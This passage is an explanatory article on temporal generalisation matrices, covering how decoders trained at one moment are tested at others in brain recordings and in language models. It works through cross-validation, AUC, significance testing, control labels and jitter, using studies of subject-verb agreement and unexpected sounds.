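# Temporal generalisation matrices: tracking when and where a representation can be decoded during sequence processing

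## What it means to decode a representation over time

A temporal generalisation matrix is a table of scores, each showing how well a simple classifier trained on a system's internal activity at one moment works on its activity at another. The matrix shows when a piece of information is available and whether it keeps the same form over time. Neuroscientists developed the method to follow information through the brain in the fractions of a second after a sight or sound, and other researchers later applied it to artificial neural networks that process speech and text.

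A language model is a network that reads a sentence such as "The boys near the car greet the guy" one word at a time and gives a probability to every possible next word. After "car", it should give "greet" a higher probability than "greets", because the subject is the plural "boys", even though the nearest noun is singular and matches the wrong verb. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) reports that a network with two layers of 650 units gave the correct verb the higher probability in 92% of 600 sentences of this pattern. The network's activity must therefore distinguish "boys" from "boy" throughout "near", "the" and "car". The question is where in the activity this information is, and whether it is in the same place at each word.

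### Activity, labels and decoders

After each word, every unit in the network has a numerical value. The 650 values in one layer, taken in a fixed order, form a vector, or a point in 650-dimensional space. An eight-word sentence gives eight points per layer. In a brain recording, the vector's entries are the firing rates of neurons or the readings of sensors around the head, and there is a new vector every few milliseconds.

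The label is the property the researcher wants to decode from the activity, here the grammatical number of the subject. Every vector from the example sentence has the label "plural", including the one at "near", which has no number of its own.

A decoder is a classifier that predicts the label from the vector. Language-model papers call it a probe or, as in *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), a diagnostic classifier. Most decoders in this field are linear. A linear decoder multiplies each value in the vector by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "plural" if the sum is above a threshold. Training finds weights that put the plural examples on one side of the threshold and the singular ones on the other.

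A linear decoder is crude, but a more powerful one could give misleading results. *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) explains why with the example of a face. The first visual area of the cortex already contains all the information needed to identify the face, but in a tangled form. A sufficiently powerful decoder could untangle it, and its success would then reflect the decoder's computation more than the brain's. *Dynamic Population Coding of Category Information in Inferior Temporal and Prefrontal Cortex* (Meyers, Freedman and colleagues, 2008) adds that a weighted sum resembles what a neuron does with its inputs, so a linear decoder's score indicates what information the next neurons could extract. The same argument applies to language models, whose last layer also uses weighted sums to compute word probabilities.

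A decoder with 650 weights can separate a few hundred distinct vectors almost perfectly even if their labels are random. Its score on the training examples therefore means very little, so researchers test it on held-out data, which are examples not used to choose the weights. Meyers and colleagues, for instance, took five recordings for each picture their monkeys saw, trained on four, and tested on the fifth, repeating this until each recording had been used once for testing.

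The score must also be compared with chance level, which is what guessing would achieve. Chance is 50% for two equally common labels and much lower when there are many. Information is decodable when a decoder beats chance on held-out data. When Meyers and colleagues decoded which of 42 pictures a monkey was looking at, they reached 17.5% in one brain area. That is about seven times chance for 42 options, though it would be far below chance for telling singular from plural.

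Even then, the decoder may have found something other than what the researcher intended. If the second noun in the data always matched the subject in number, as in "the boys near the cars", a decoder at the second noun could score perfectly by detecting the number of the word just read. Lakretz and colleagues varied the two nouns independently for this kind of reason. A sentence whose nouns differ in number, such as the one about the boys and the car, is a better test.

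### Why one curve is not enough

The obvious way to follow information through time is to train a new decoder at each moment, score it at that same moment, and plot the scores as a curve. The curve shows when the information becomes decodable and for how long. If it stays high from "boys" to "car", the subject's grammatical number is available throughout, but the curve doesn't show whether the network stores the number in one place until the verb.

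A hypothetical network with four units could represent the subject's number in two ways. In the first version, one unit becomes active when the subject is plural and stays active until the verb, so the code lasts. In the second, the first unit is active only at "boys", the second at "near", the third at "the" and the fourth at "car", so the information passes from unit to unit. A new decoder trained at each word is always right in both versions, because it puts its weight on whichever unit is informative there. The versions can be distinguished only by testing the decoder from "boys" at the later words without changing its weights, which works in the first version and fails in the second.

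| Decoder and code | Score at "boys" | Score at "near" | Score at "the" | Score at "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New decoder at each word, lasting code | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New decoder at each word, chain of codes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Decoder from "boys" throughout, lasting code | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Decoder from "boys" throughout, chain of codes | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

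King and Dehaene made the same point with simulated brain signals, and real neurons can behave like the chain. In *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex*, Stokes, Kusunoki and colleagues (2013) decoded which cue a monkey had seen at the start of a trial. When they trained a new decoder for each moment, the score peaked about 230 milliseconds after the cue appeared and stayed fairly level into the waiting period that followed. However, a decoder trained on the activity between 100 and 150 milliseconds was at chance soon after 200 milliseconds, which shows that the code had changed in a way the level scores did not reveal.

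A single decoder trained on all time steps can make a network seem to lose information that it still holds. Giulianelli and colleagues first trained one decoder on the vectors from all the words of their sentences together. It scored best at or just after the subject and the verb, and noticeably worse in between, as if the network had partly lost the grammatical number and then recovered it. But the network often still favoured the correct verb, so it must have kept the number somewhere. They concluded that the network represented number differently between the subject and the verb, and that a single set of weights for the whole sentence fitted this representation badly.

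The remedy is to train a separate decoder at each moment, freeze its weights, and test it at every moment. The four words from "boys" to "car" give sixteen scores, arranged in a square table with training time down the side and test time along the top. The diagonal scores, where training and test times are the same, form the old decoding curve. The off-diagonal scores add new information, because a decoder that works at another time has found a pattern present at both times.

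A low off-diagonal score can occur without a change of code. If the decoder from "boys" scores 70% at "car" and the decoder from "car" also scores only 70% there, grammatical number has probably become harder to read without changing its form. If the decoder from "car" scores 95%, the weights from "boys" miss most of what can be decoded at "car", but this could still be because noisy activity at "boys" produced poor weights. *Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation during sensory distraction*, a study of people holding the tilt of a striped pattern in memory, therefore counts a code as dynamic when the diagonal is above chance and scores fall both when a decoder from the earlier time is tested at the later one and when a decoder from the later time is tested at the earlier one.

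### Where the method comes from

Meyers and colleagues used this test in 2008, before it had its current name, to reanalyse recordings from monkeys that had learned to sort pictures into cats and dogs. They trained decoders on the firing rates in one 150-millisecond window, tested them on the others, and plotted training time against test time. The best scores lay along the diagonal, where the two times matched. In *Distributed Fading Memory for Stimulus Properties in the Primary Visual Cortex*, Nikolić, Häusler and colleagues (2009) flashed letters at lightly anaesthetised cats and found that decoders fell to chance outside the interval they were trained on. Sometimes they did worse than chance, as happens when a pattern returns with its sign reversed.

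Carlson, Hogendoorn and colleagues (2011), in *High temporal resolution decoding of object position and category*, later used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head, to decode where in a person's visual field an object had appeared. King and Dehaene report that a decoder trained on data from when the picture appeared performed below chance on data from when it disappeared. *The neural decoding toolbox*, a software package, could already plot the whole table, under the name "temporal cross-training matrix".

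In 2014, King and Dehaene took an existing test that, they noted, researchers had used only sporadically, and turned it into a general method for any recording with good time resolution. They gave the method the name it still has, simulated seven ways activity might unfold to show what matrix each would produce, and set nine published examples side by side. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues applied the method, by name, to a language model, and Dehaene co-wrote the 2019 work on "the boys near the car".

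### What counts as time

In brain studies, researchers measure time in milliseconds from an event such as the appearance of a picture. A network that reads text has no such clock, so they count steps instead. A recurrent network updates its activity once per word, so the natural unit is one word. For a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, the unit is the token position, which is the place of a word or word piece in the input. Researchers also compare a transformer's layers, the successive stages of computation at each position. Layers measure depth of processing rather than progress through the text, but the procedure is the same, with training at one layer and testing at another. In a conversation, each step can be a whole turn, represented by one vector.

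The network under study has finished learning before decoding begins, so "training time" refers only to the moment whose activity the decoder learned from.

The method also requires the same event to fall at the same time in every example. Giulianelli and colleagues met this condition by selecting sentences in which the misleading noun came exactly three words after the subject and the verb exactly six. In King and Dehaene's simulations, jitter in the onset of the activity blurred the pattern along both axes of the matrix, so a brief event could look like a longer one.

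The type of network matters even more when reading a matrix. A recurrent network has one state of fixed size. At each word, it combines the word with the previous state to make a new state, which replaces the old one. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) explains that the prediction of the network that read about the boys and the car depends on the current word and the previous state. The network cannot look back at "boys", so the word's grammatical number is lost unless each new state preserves it.

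That network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent design that makes such survival easier. Each unit has a memory cell with adjustable controls called gates. The forget gate sets how much of the cell's old content remains, from nothing at 0 to all of it at 1, and the input gate sets how much new content enters. If a cell takes in "plural" at "boys" and then keeps its forget gate near 1 and its input gate near 0, it will still hold almost the same value when the verb is due. The network doesn't have to use its cells this way, and could instead pass the grammatical number from one group of units to another.

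A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to that vector. An operation called attention lets a position draw on the vectors of earlier positions. In a language model that reads from left to right, later words do not change the vectors at "boys", so the model can still retrieve the noun's grammatical number from them when it reaches "car" and has to predict the verb.

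The same score can therefore mean different things in a recurrent network and a transformer. Suppose a decoder is at chance at "near", but the model still gets the verb right. A recurrent network carries forward only its state after "near", so the subject's number must be in that state, either in a form the decoder missed or in a part the researcher left out. In a transformer, the number may never have entered the vector at "near", because the model can still get it from the vector at "boys".

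## How the matrix is computed

The computation starts from labelled sequences and the activity each one produces at T successive moments. For eight-word sentences, T is 8. The steps are:

1. Align the sequences to a common event, such as the subject noun or the appearance of a picture.
2. Collect the activity vector of every sequence at each of the T moments, together with the sequence's label.
3. Divide the sequences into groups called folds, keeping each sequence whole. Set one fold aside for testing and use the others for training.
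4. At each moment t, fit a decoder to the training sequences' vectors from that moment. This gives T decoders.
5. Freeze the decoders and score each one on the test sequences' vectors from every moment u. Write the score in row t, column u.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with each of the other folds as the test fold, and average the resulting matrices.

Each fold requires T fits and T × T scores. With five folds, an eight-word sequence requires 40 fits and 320 scores, while a brain recording with 200 time points requires 1,000 fits and 200,000 scores. The fits usually account for most of the computing time, because scoring takes only one weighted sum per test vector.

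King and Dehaene put training time on the vertical axis, so a row shows when one decoder works, and a column shows which decoders work at one moment. Some papers swap the axes, which mirrors the matrix across its diagonal, so it helps to check the labels before comparing the two halves.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dynamics of Ensemble Face Representations Under Magnocellular- and Parvocellular-Biased Visual Inputs*, followed these steps with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. Twenty-four people judged whether faces looked more masculine or more feminine. The researchers aligned the recordings to when each picture appeared, averaged trials in pairs to reduce noise, and cut the result into 30-millisecond windows that started 15 milliseconds apart. Each window held six readings from each of 60 electrodes, so each vector had 360 values. In each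 window, they fitted a logistic regression, a common linear decoder, with five-fold cross-validation. They scored the decoder by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a random example of one class a higher score than a random example of the other.

Neighbouring windows in this design share half their readings, so a decoder trained on one window will tend to work in the next even if the code is changing fast. Li and colleagues therefore ignored cells within 90 milliseconds of the diagonal when they summarised how stable the code was. For the same reason, Oh, Kim and Kang (2019), who smoothed their EEG over 100 milliseconds, left out cells within 50 milliseconds of the diagonal in *Ensemble representations reveal distinct neural coding of visual working memory*.

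### Why each sequence stays whole

Off-diagonal cells need held-out sequences as much as diagonal cells do, even though their training and test vectors come from different moments. Vectors from the same sequence resemble each other in ways unrelated to the label. A recurrent network, for instance, computes its state at "near" partly from its state at "boys". If the same sentence supplied a training vector at "boys" and a test vector at "near", a decoder that had memorised some peculiarity of the sentence could use it to classify the test vector correctly, and the matrix would seem to show a lasting code.

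The opposite error is to hold out sequences for the off-diagonal cells but not for the diagonal. *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex* (Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017) points out that the diagonal would then be higher for the trivial reason that its decoders were tested on the same sequences they were trained on.

Language models pose the same problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained decoders on the vectors that models produce while writing out their reasoning, one vector per token. They assigned whole questions to folds so that no decoder was tested on reasoning it had been trained on, since the vectors from one piece of reasoning are strongly correlated.

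### What a cell's score depends on

A simple model shows what determines the score in a cell. Suppose half the sequences are plural and half are singular. At moment t, the plural vectors scatter around mₜ + aₜ and the singular ones around mₜ − aₜ, where mₜ is the average activity at that moment and aₜ is the part that depends on the label. The scatter follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ in every direction.

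The best decoder for moment t measures how far each vector lies along the direction of aₜ, and answers "plural" if the vector lies beyond mₜ. At another moment u, the plural vectors scatter around mᵤ + aᵤ. Let θ be the angle between aₜ and aᵤ, and assume for now that the average has not moved, so that mᵤ equals mₜ. Along the decoder's direction, the plural vectors then lie on average |aᵤ| cos θ above the threshold, where |aᵤ| is the length of aᵤ. The singular vectors lie equally far below it. The noise along this direction still has standard deviation σ, so the decoder is right with probability

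accuracy = Φ(|aᵤ| cos θ / σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

For the AUC, take one random plural vector and one random singular vector. Their scores differ by 2|aᵤ| cos θ on average. Each score has its own noise, so the difference has standard deviation √2 σ. The plural vector scores higher with probability

AUC = Φ(√2 |aᵤ| cos θ / σ).

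Suppose the label's effect is 1.5 times the noise, so that |aᵤ|/σ = 1.5. If the two directions coincide, the cosine is 1 and accuracy is Φ(1.5), or 0.93. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5 and accuracy drops to 0.77. At 90 degrees the cosine is 0 and the decoder is at chance, although a new decoder trained at u would still score 0.93. At 120 degrees the cosine is −0.5 and accuracy is 0.23. This below-chance generalisation occurs because the pattern has partly reversed. If the cosine stays near 1 for a whole period, the matrix shows a square of high scores, but if the cosine falls quickly to 0, high scores appear only in a band along the diagonal.

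Effects in brain recordings can be far weaker than in this example. Li and colleagues' decoders, when tested at their own training times, reached an average AUC of 0.540 between 95 and 300 milliseconds after low-contrast groups of faces appeared. In the model, that corresponds to an effect about 0.07 times the noise.

### Accuracy and AUC

The average activity often does move between moments. Let δ be the distance it moves along the decoder's direction. Every score at moment u then rises by δ while the threshold stays where it was. For plural vectors the margin grows to |aᵤ| cos θ + δ, and for singular vectors it shrinks to |aᵤ| cos θ − δ. Accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

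accuracy = ½ Φ((|aᵤ| cos θ + δ)/σ) + ½ Φ((|aᵤ| cos θ − δ)/σ).

If δ = 3σ and the cosine is 1, the label has exactly the same effect at both moments. The decoder classifies nearly every plural correctly but also classifies 93% of the singulars as plural, so its accuracy falls from 0.93 to 0.53. The AUC remains 0.98 because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order.

| Cosine between the two directions | Accuracy, no shift | Accuracy, shift of 3σ | AUC, with or without the shift |
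|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

A large shift makes decoding accuracy almost the same for a stable code, a changed code and a reversed code. King and Dehaene recommend AUC because a decoder may put all the trials in one category during generalisation.

The problem is likely to be serious in language models. The vectors at "boys" and "near" differ because one word is a noun and the other a preposition, regardless of whether the subject is singular or plural. Some of that difference will usually lie along the decoder's direction. A matrix of accuracies could then show high accuracy on the diagonal and chance everywhere else, which would wrongly suggest that the network recoded grammatical number at every word when only the average vector had changed.

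Subtracting each moment's own average from its vectors also removes the shift. Neither remedy works if the shift varies between sentences, for example because different words follow the subject. That variation acts as noise and lowers the AUC too. Accuracy is still useful for the narrower question of whether a reader with fixed weights and a fixed threshold could use the information at both moments.

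The assumption of round noise also matters. If one unit carries the label plus some noise, and a second unit carries only the same noise, a good decoder subtracts the second from the first. It therefore gives a large weight to a unit that contains no information about the label. If the noise in the two units later becomes independent, the subtraction adds noise instead of removing it, and the score drops even though the label still affects the first unit exactly as before.

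Mehrafarin and Konstas found that their decoders' weights depended on more than the label's effect on the activity. If the noise were equally large in every direction and training data were unlimited, the weights would point along the difference between the two class averages, and the cosine between them would be 1. They compared the weights with an estimate of the label's effect that was almost identical to this difference, and the median cosine was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. When a decoder stops working, this therefore doesn't prove that the label's effect has changed.

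### Why the two halves of the matrix differ

The formulas contain |aᵤ| but not |aₜ|, so with an ideal decoder only the signal's strength at test time affects the score. If the code is the same at a weak moment and a strong one, training on the weak moment and testing on the strong one should give a higher score than the reverse. In King and Dehaene's simulations of activity that slowly ramped up, however, decoders generalised better from strong signals to weak ones than from weak to strong.

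Real decoders learn from limited, noisy data. With N training sequences and d units, the estimate of aₜ has an error of length about σ√(d/N). When the true effect is much smaller than this error, the decoder's direction is mostly noise. If we define s = |aₜ|/σ, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is roughly s/√(s² + d/N). The table below applies this formula to a weak moment (s = 0.5) and a strong one (s = 1.5) with the same code.

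| Training moment | Test moment | Accuracy, unlimited training data | Accuracy, as many sequences as units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Weak | Weak | 0.69 | 0.59 |

With limited data, training on the strong moment gives a better decoder whichever moment it is tested on. The gap between the two off-diagonal cells shrinks from 24 points to 9, and with ten times as many units as sequences it is less than one point. The gap never reverses in this model. Poor training data can therefore explain only part of King and Dehaene's result, and the rest must come from something the model leaves out, such as how a particular decoder sets its weights. *Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation during sensory distraction* reports simulations with a different kind of decoder, in which accuracy also depended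 more on the quality of the training data than on the quality of the test data.

An asymmetric matrix doesn't show that the code itself changed, because the signal may only have been stronger at some moments than at others. The direction of the asymmetry also depends partly on the decoder and the amount of data.

### Which scores are more than luck

A matrix with 200 time points has 40,000 cells. If a researcher tested each cell separately at the 5% level, about 2,000 would appear significant even if the activity contained no information about the label.

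Permutation tests estimate the decoding scores that chance alone can produce. Oh and colleagues, who decoded the tilt of lines held in memory, shuffled the labels among the trials, refitted their decoders, and repeated this 1,000 times. A quicker method uses the participants' finished matrices. If the data contain no information about what is being decoded, a participant's score should be as likely to fall a given distance above chance as the same distance below it. The researcher therefore randomly flips the signs of these differences many times and compares the real result with the flipped ones. *Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation during sensory distraction* uses this method.

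Sign-flipping relies on that symmetry, which can fail. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues showed that when samples are small and effects weak, cross-validated accuracies have a skewed distribution, in which the most common values lie above chance but some fall far below it. In an extreme case, with ten plural and ten singular sentences, holding out one plural leaves nine plurals and ten singulars. A decoder that has found no signal and always predicts the more common label will predict "singular" and be wrong. The same happens in reverse when a singular is held out, so the decoder's accuracy is 0% rather than 50%. Shuffling the labels guards against this because the shuffled data go through the same folds and have the same bias. In a small data set, a few scores below chance are weak evidence that a pattern has reversed.

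Cluster tests correct for the large number of cells being tested. Spaak and colleagues reason that a real effect should last for several consecutive time points, whereas a false positive is just as likely to appear in an isolated cell. They marked every cell whose score exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled results, joined neighbouring marked cells into clusters, and added up the scores in each cluster. They then compared the largest total with the largest totals from 1,000 shuffled data sets. The result applies to the whole cluster, so the cluster's edges show only roughly when the information appeared or disappeared.

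Oh and colleagues did not correct their tests for the number of cells, in order to make them more sensitive, so small isolated patches in their matrices deserve less weight. Like Li and colleagues, they tested only for scores above chance, which cannot confirm a reversal.

### When a low score counts as a change of code

*Testing sensory evidence against mnemonic templates* counts the off-diagonal cell in row t, column u as evidence of a dynamic code only if its score is significantly below both the score for training and testing at t and the score for training and testing at u. The first comparison shows that the decoder worked at its own training time, and the second shows that the information was decodable at the test time. Together they are meant to separate a change of code from a poor decoder or a weak signal.

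In the table of weak and strong moments, both off-diagonal scores in the limited-data column, 0.66 and 0.75, lie between the diagonal scores of 0.59 and 0.89, so neither meets the criterion. This is correct, because the code is the same at both moments. In the simulations in *Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation during sensory distraction*, the researchers varied the noise in artificial data and in real brain scans, and again no cell scored below both of its corresponding diagonal cells.

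Chopurian, Weber and Christophel (2026), in *Sensory modality- and load-dependent changes across cortical working memory representations*, are more cautious. They scanned the brains of 81 people who were remembering tilted patterns, sounds or one of each, and applied the criterion to the tilts. They found dynamic matrix cells for visual cortex, but warn that a weakening signal during the trial could have contributed to them. The simulations make this less likely, although they varied the amount of noise rather than how it was shared between measurements. A change in shared noise can lower a score without any change in the label's effect, as the example of the two units shows.

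The criterion can also miss real changes. Chopurian and colleagues found that decoders for a frontal region generalised only to neighbouring time points late in the delay, yet no cell counted as dynamic. They suggest that the narrow generalisation may reflect a lack of statistical power. When the diagonal is barely above chance, an off-diagonal score has little room to fall significantly below it. Comparing the number of dynamic cells between brain regions or network layers is therefore risky unless their diagonals are similar.

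Oh and colleagues also define a cell as stable if its accuracy is above chance and not significantly below that of either matching diagonal cell. The second condition is easy to meet when data are scarce, because a real drop may fail to reach significance. A cell can also count as dynamic when the representations at the two moments are related. With enough data, an accuracy of 0.77 between two moments that each score 0.93 on the diagonal would count as dynamic, even though the two directions are only 60 degrees apart and the decoder still works fairly well.

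### Control labels

Significance tests rule out luck, but a decoder can still beat chance by detecting something that merely accompanies the label. Researchers can measure how much this shortcut would help by training the same kind of decoder on control labels that can be predicted only from the shortcut.

Mehrafarin and Konstas had two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, write out their reasoning on questions from 25 tasks. They then took the vector at each token of the reasoning and inserted it into a second run of the model, in which the prompt asked for the answer alone. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the model now answered correctly, and "failed" otherwise. Linear decoders predicted these labels on held-out questions with an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

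However, vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A decoder could therefore do well by detecting a vector's position in the text. The researchers tested this with two sets of control labels:

- They gave all vectors at the same position one random label, so that a decoder could succeed only by detecting position. The average AUC was 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen.
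- They shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position. This kept each position's success rate but broke the link between a label and its question. The average AUC was 0.55 and 0.53.

Position therefore explains only a small part of the original scores. The exception was Qwen on a task about judging causes, where the real decoder reached only 0.52, slightly below the first control.

Each decoder in a temporal generalisation matrix learns from a single moment, so it cannot exploit differences in position, but it can still exploit the identity of the words. If the sentences contain only a few different nouns, a decoder trained at the subject might learn separately that "boys" and "dogs" are plural, without finding a pattern common to plurals. One control gives each noun form an arbitrary label that stays the same in every sentence. If a decoder learns these labels as well as the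 real ones, its success with the real ones is little evidence that it has found a representation of grammatical number. Testing the decoder on nouns that never appeared in training also guards against this problem.

Off-diagonal cells need their own controls, because a shortcut may work at some times but not others. Mehrafarin and Konstas ran a similar control across tasks instead of times. When they tested each decoder on every other task, the average AUC was 0.66 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen, compared with 0.52 and 0.51 for decoders trained on shuffled labels. They omitted the control with random position labels from this test because those labels are unrelated across tasks.

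### Decodable does not mean used

Even a score that passes all these tests shows only that the information is present in a form the decoder can read. The researcher fitted the decoder's weights to predict the label, but the network's own weights determine what affects its output. For example, a unit with no outgoing connections that is active whenever the subject is plural would allow perfect decoding but have no influence on the verb.

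Mehrafarin and Konstas's results show that being able to decode a distinction doesn't guarantee being able to use it to control a model's answers. For each question, they computed a direction from the averages of its recovering and failed vectors, and turned the last vector of the answer-only prompt to point that way. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. When they instead used the average of these directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy was 46% and 50%, no better than with no change. Yet their decoders could tell recovering from failed vectors on questions not used in training. This doesn't prove that the models don't use the distinction, since the shared direction was an average and not the decoder's own weights, but the decoders' success gave no indication that the shared direction would fail.

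King and Dehaene propose that decoders should aim to match people's performance and fail on the same trials. Such a match would suggest that the decoder and the brain rely on the same information, but it would still be only a correlation. To test whether the information is used, researchers must intervene on the activity and check whether the output changes, as Giulianelli and colleagues did for subject–verb agreement.

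## Unexpected sounds in the human brain: a diagonal and a square

An unexpected sound produces two separate responses in the brain. The mismatch negativity peaks 100 to 150 milliseconds after the sound, comes mainly from auditory areas, and occurs even when the listener isn't paying attention. The P300 begins at about 300 milliseconds, involves a much wider set of regions, and depends heavily on whether the listener notices the surprise.

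In one theory, the mismatch negativity is a prediction error, the difference between the sound the brain expected and the one it received. This error passes from one brain area to the next until one can account for it. A common theory of the P300 is that it reflects the brain updating its working memory, the small store of information in use. King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014) tested these theories with temporal generalisation matrices in *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds*. An error moving through a series of areas should give high scores only near the diagonal, whereas information held in working memory should keep the same pattern of activity over time, so high scores should fill a square.

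### Two kinds of surprise

Nine people listened to sequences of five sounds during MEG recordings. The five sounds were either identical, or the fifth differed from the other four (a local novelty). In each block, one sequence made up 80% of the trials, and the rare one was a global novelty. Five identical sounds were therefore a global novelty in blocks where the fifth sound usually differed.

This arrangement separates the two kinds of novelty. For local novelty, King and colleagues compared 390 sequences with a changed ending to 390 without one, regardless of whether the sequences were common or rare. For global novelty, they compared 600 common sequences with 180 rare ones, and weighted the trials so that both endings counted equally. A decoder therefore could not identify the rare sequences just by detecting a change in the last sound.

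They trained a linear support vector machine decoder for each person and time point, using readings from 306 sensors. They tested each decoder on held-out trials with ten-fold cross-validation and scored it by AUC.

For local novelty, the diagonal peaked at 0.70 about 120 milliseconds after the fifth sound began, and stayed above chance until about 450 milliseconds. No decoder worked for that whole period. On average, a decoder beat chance for about 100 milliseconds and matched the diagonal for about 50. This produced a diagonal band, which is consistent with an error moving through several stages.

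In the early part of the band, the decoder trained at 114 milliseconds had an AUC of 0.71 at its own training time but only 0.34 at 200 milliseconds, so the pattern had partly reversed. A single pattern changing sign cannot explain this, because the diagonal would have dropped to chance as the pattern's strength passed through zero, and it did not. King and colleagues suggest that inhibition may have followed excitation in the same area, or that electrical currents there may have changed direction. They regard only the part of the band after 150 milliseconds as a clear chain.

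Reversals can also be artefacts. Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023), in *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, warn that high-pass filters, which remove slow drifts from a recording, can leave an echo of the opposite sign after a response. They suspect this explains many published reversals. King and colleagues report using a low-pass filter, which removes fast fluctuations, but no high-pass filter, so the artefact is a less obvious explanation for their result.

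For global novelty, the diagonal was fairly level from about 150 milliseconds until the recordings ended at 700, with an AUC of 0.66 at 350 milliseconds. Most decoders worked about equally well throughout this period, which made the matrix nearly square. Before 350 milliseconds, the diagonal was slightly higher than the cells around it, so the pattern was still changing a little. The pattern may have lasted beyond 700 milliseconds.

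The square fits the working-memory theory only loosely. The decoders distinguished rare sequences from common ones, so their success shows that a response to rarity lasted, but not that the brain held the sounds themselves in memory. King and colleagues also leave open whether the activity reflects the contents of working memory or the process of updating them.

### Seven shapes

The diagonal and the square are two of the seven shapes that King and Dehaene simulated. Each simulation used one or more sources, meaning brain regions or groups of regions whose activity reaches the sensors in a fixed pattern.

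| Shape | Underlying activity | Diagonal | Off-diagonal cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Three sources are active at separate times | Three separate peaks | High only within each burst of activity |
| Sustained | One source stays active | High throughout | High throughout, forming a square |
| Chain | Different sources are active one after another | High throughout | High only near the diagonal |
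| Reactivated | An early source becomes active again later | High throughout | High near the diagonal and in patches where the early and late periods meet |
| Oscillating | One source repeatedly changes sign | Peaks separated by dips | Alternating patches above and below chance |
| Ramping | One source slowly grows stronger | Rises gradually | Broad generalisation, with a slight asymmetry |
| Jittered | Activity starts at different times in different trials | Rises and falls gradually | Blurred along both axes |

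The sustained, chain and reactivated simulations have the same diagonal, so only the off-diagonal cells can distinguish them. *Decoding Analyses Show Dynamic Waxing and Waning of Event-Related Potentials* reports a possible case of reactivation in healthy people who heard tones of unusual duration. Most of their matrices had a diagonal band and an off-diagonal patch, where decoders trained between 100 and 250 milliseconds worked again between 400 and 600 milliseconds.

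A formula that King and colleagues used for their own simulations explains most of the shapes. Each source g has a fixed pattern c_g across the sensors and a strength A_g(t) that varies over time. The part of the activity that depends on the label is the sum over all the sources:

aₜ = Σ A_g(t) c_g.

With only one source, aₜ always lies along the same line. The cosine between any two moments when the source is active is therefore 1, or −1 if the source has changed sign. This explains the sustained, ramping and oscillating shapes. If the source's strength follows a wave that repeats every 100 milliseconds, a decoder trained at a peak scores at chance 25 milliseconds later, below chance after 50, and back at its original level after 100.

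In a chain, the cosine depends on how similar the sources' patterns are. King and colleagues drew each pattern at random across 20 simulated sensors, so the cosines average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. In one simulated person, a decoder trained on one source could therefore perform slightly above or below chance on another, but these differences tended to cancel out across the group.

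### When timing varies between trials

Jitter is a property of a set of trials, and no single trial can reveal it. It can also make one shape look like another. Suppose that source A gives way to source B abruptly in every trial, and that the two sources are equally strong and have unrelated patterns. A third of the trials switch just after moment 1, a third just after moment 2, and a third just after moment 3. At moment 2, source A is still active in two thirds of the trials, and at moment 3 in only one third. The cosines between the average effects of the label are then:

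| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Moment 2 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Moment 3 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Moment 4 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1 |

If every trial had switched between moments 2 and 3, the cosine between those moments would be 0 instead of 0.80. The jittered data look like a code that changes gradually through four forms, although each trial contains only two forms and one sudden switch.

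More jitter can make a chain of stages produce a square. If the proportion of trials in each stage stays constant throughout a period, the average effect of the label also stays constant, so a decoder trained at any moment in that period will work equally well at all the others.

*Temporally Unconstrained Decoding Reveals Consistent but Time-Varying Stages of Stimulus Processing* (Vidaurre, Myers and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated both errors with 200 simulated trials. Every trial went through the same five stages, but the stages varied in length, so the trials became less aligned over time. The matrix was sharp at first and then blurred, as if the code had become more persistent. Grouping the decoders by similarity produced more than five apparent stages. But the later stages were also set to last longer on average, so jitter may not account for all of the late blurring.

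They then analysed MEG recordings from ten people who compared the tilt of striped patterns with a tilt they had memorised. Their model used a few decoders, each of which could become active at different times in different trials. The stages followed a consistent order, but their timing varied widely. In one example session, the stages began about a quarter of a second earlier in trials with fast responses than in trials with slow ones.

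The timing of the stages also predicted reaction times in people whose trials the researchers had left out when fitting the prediction. The model uses the label to work out when each stage occurs, which gives it an unfair advantage in decoding that label. It does not use reaction times, so their link with the timing of the stages is better evidence that the variation is real.

Jitter could therefore have contributed to the square for rare sequences. If listeners took longer in some trials than in others to recognise that the whole sequence was unusual, a series of short stages could look like one lasting pattern. Jitter is less likely to explain the band for local novelty, because it tends to widen a band, but the band doesn't show how many stages there were.

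### What the sensors can show about place

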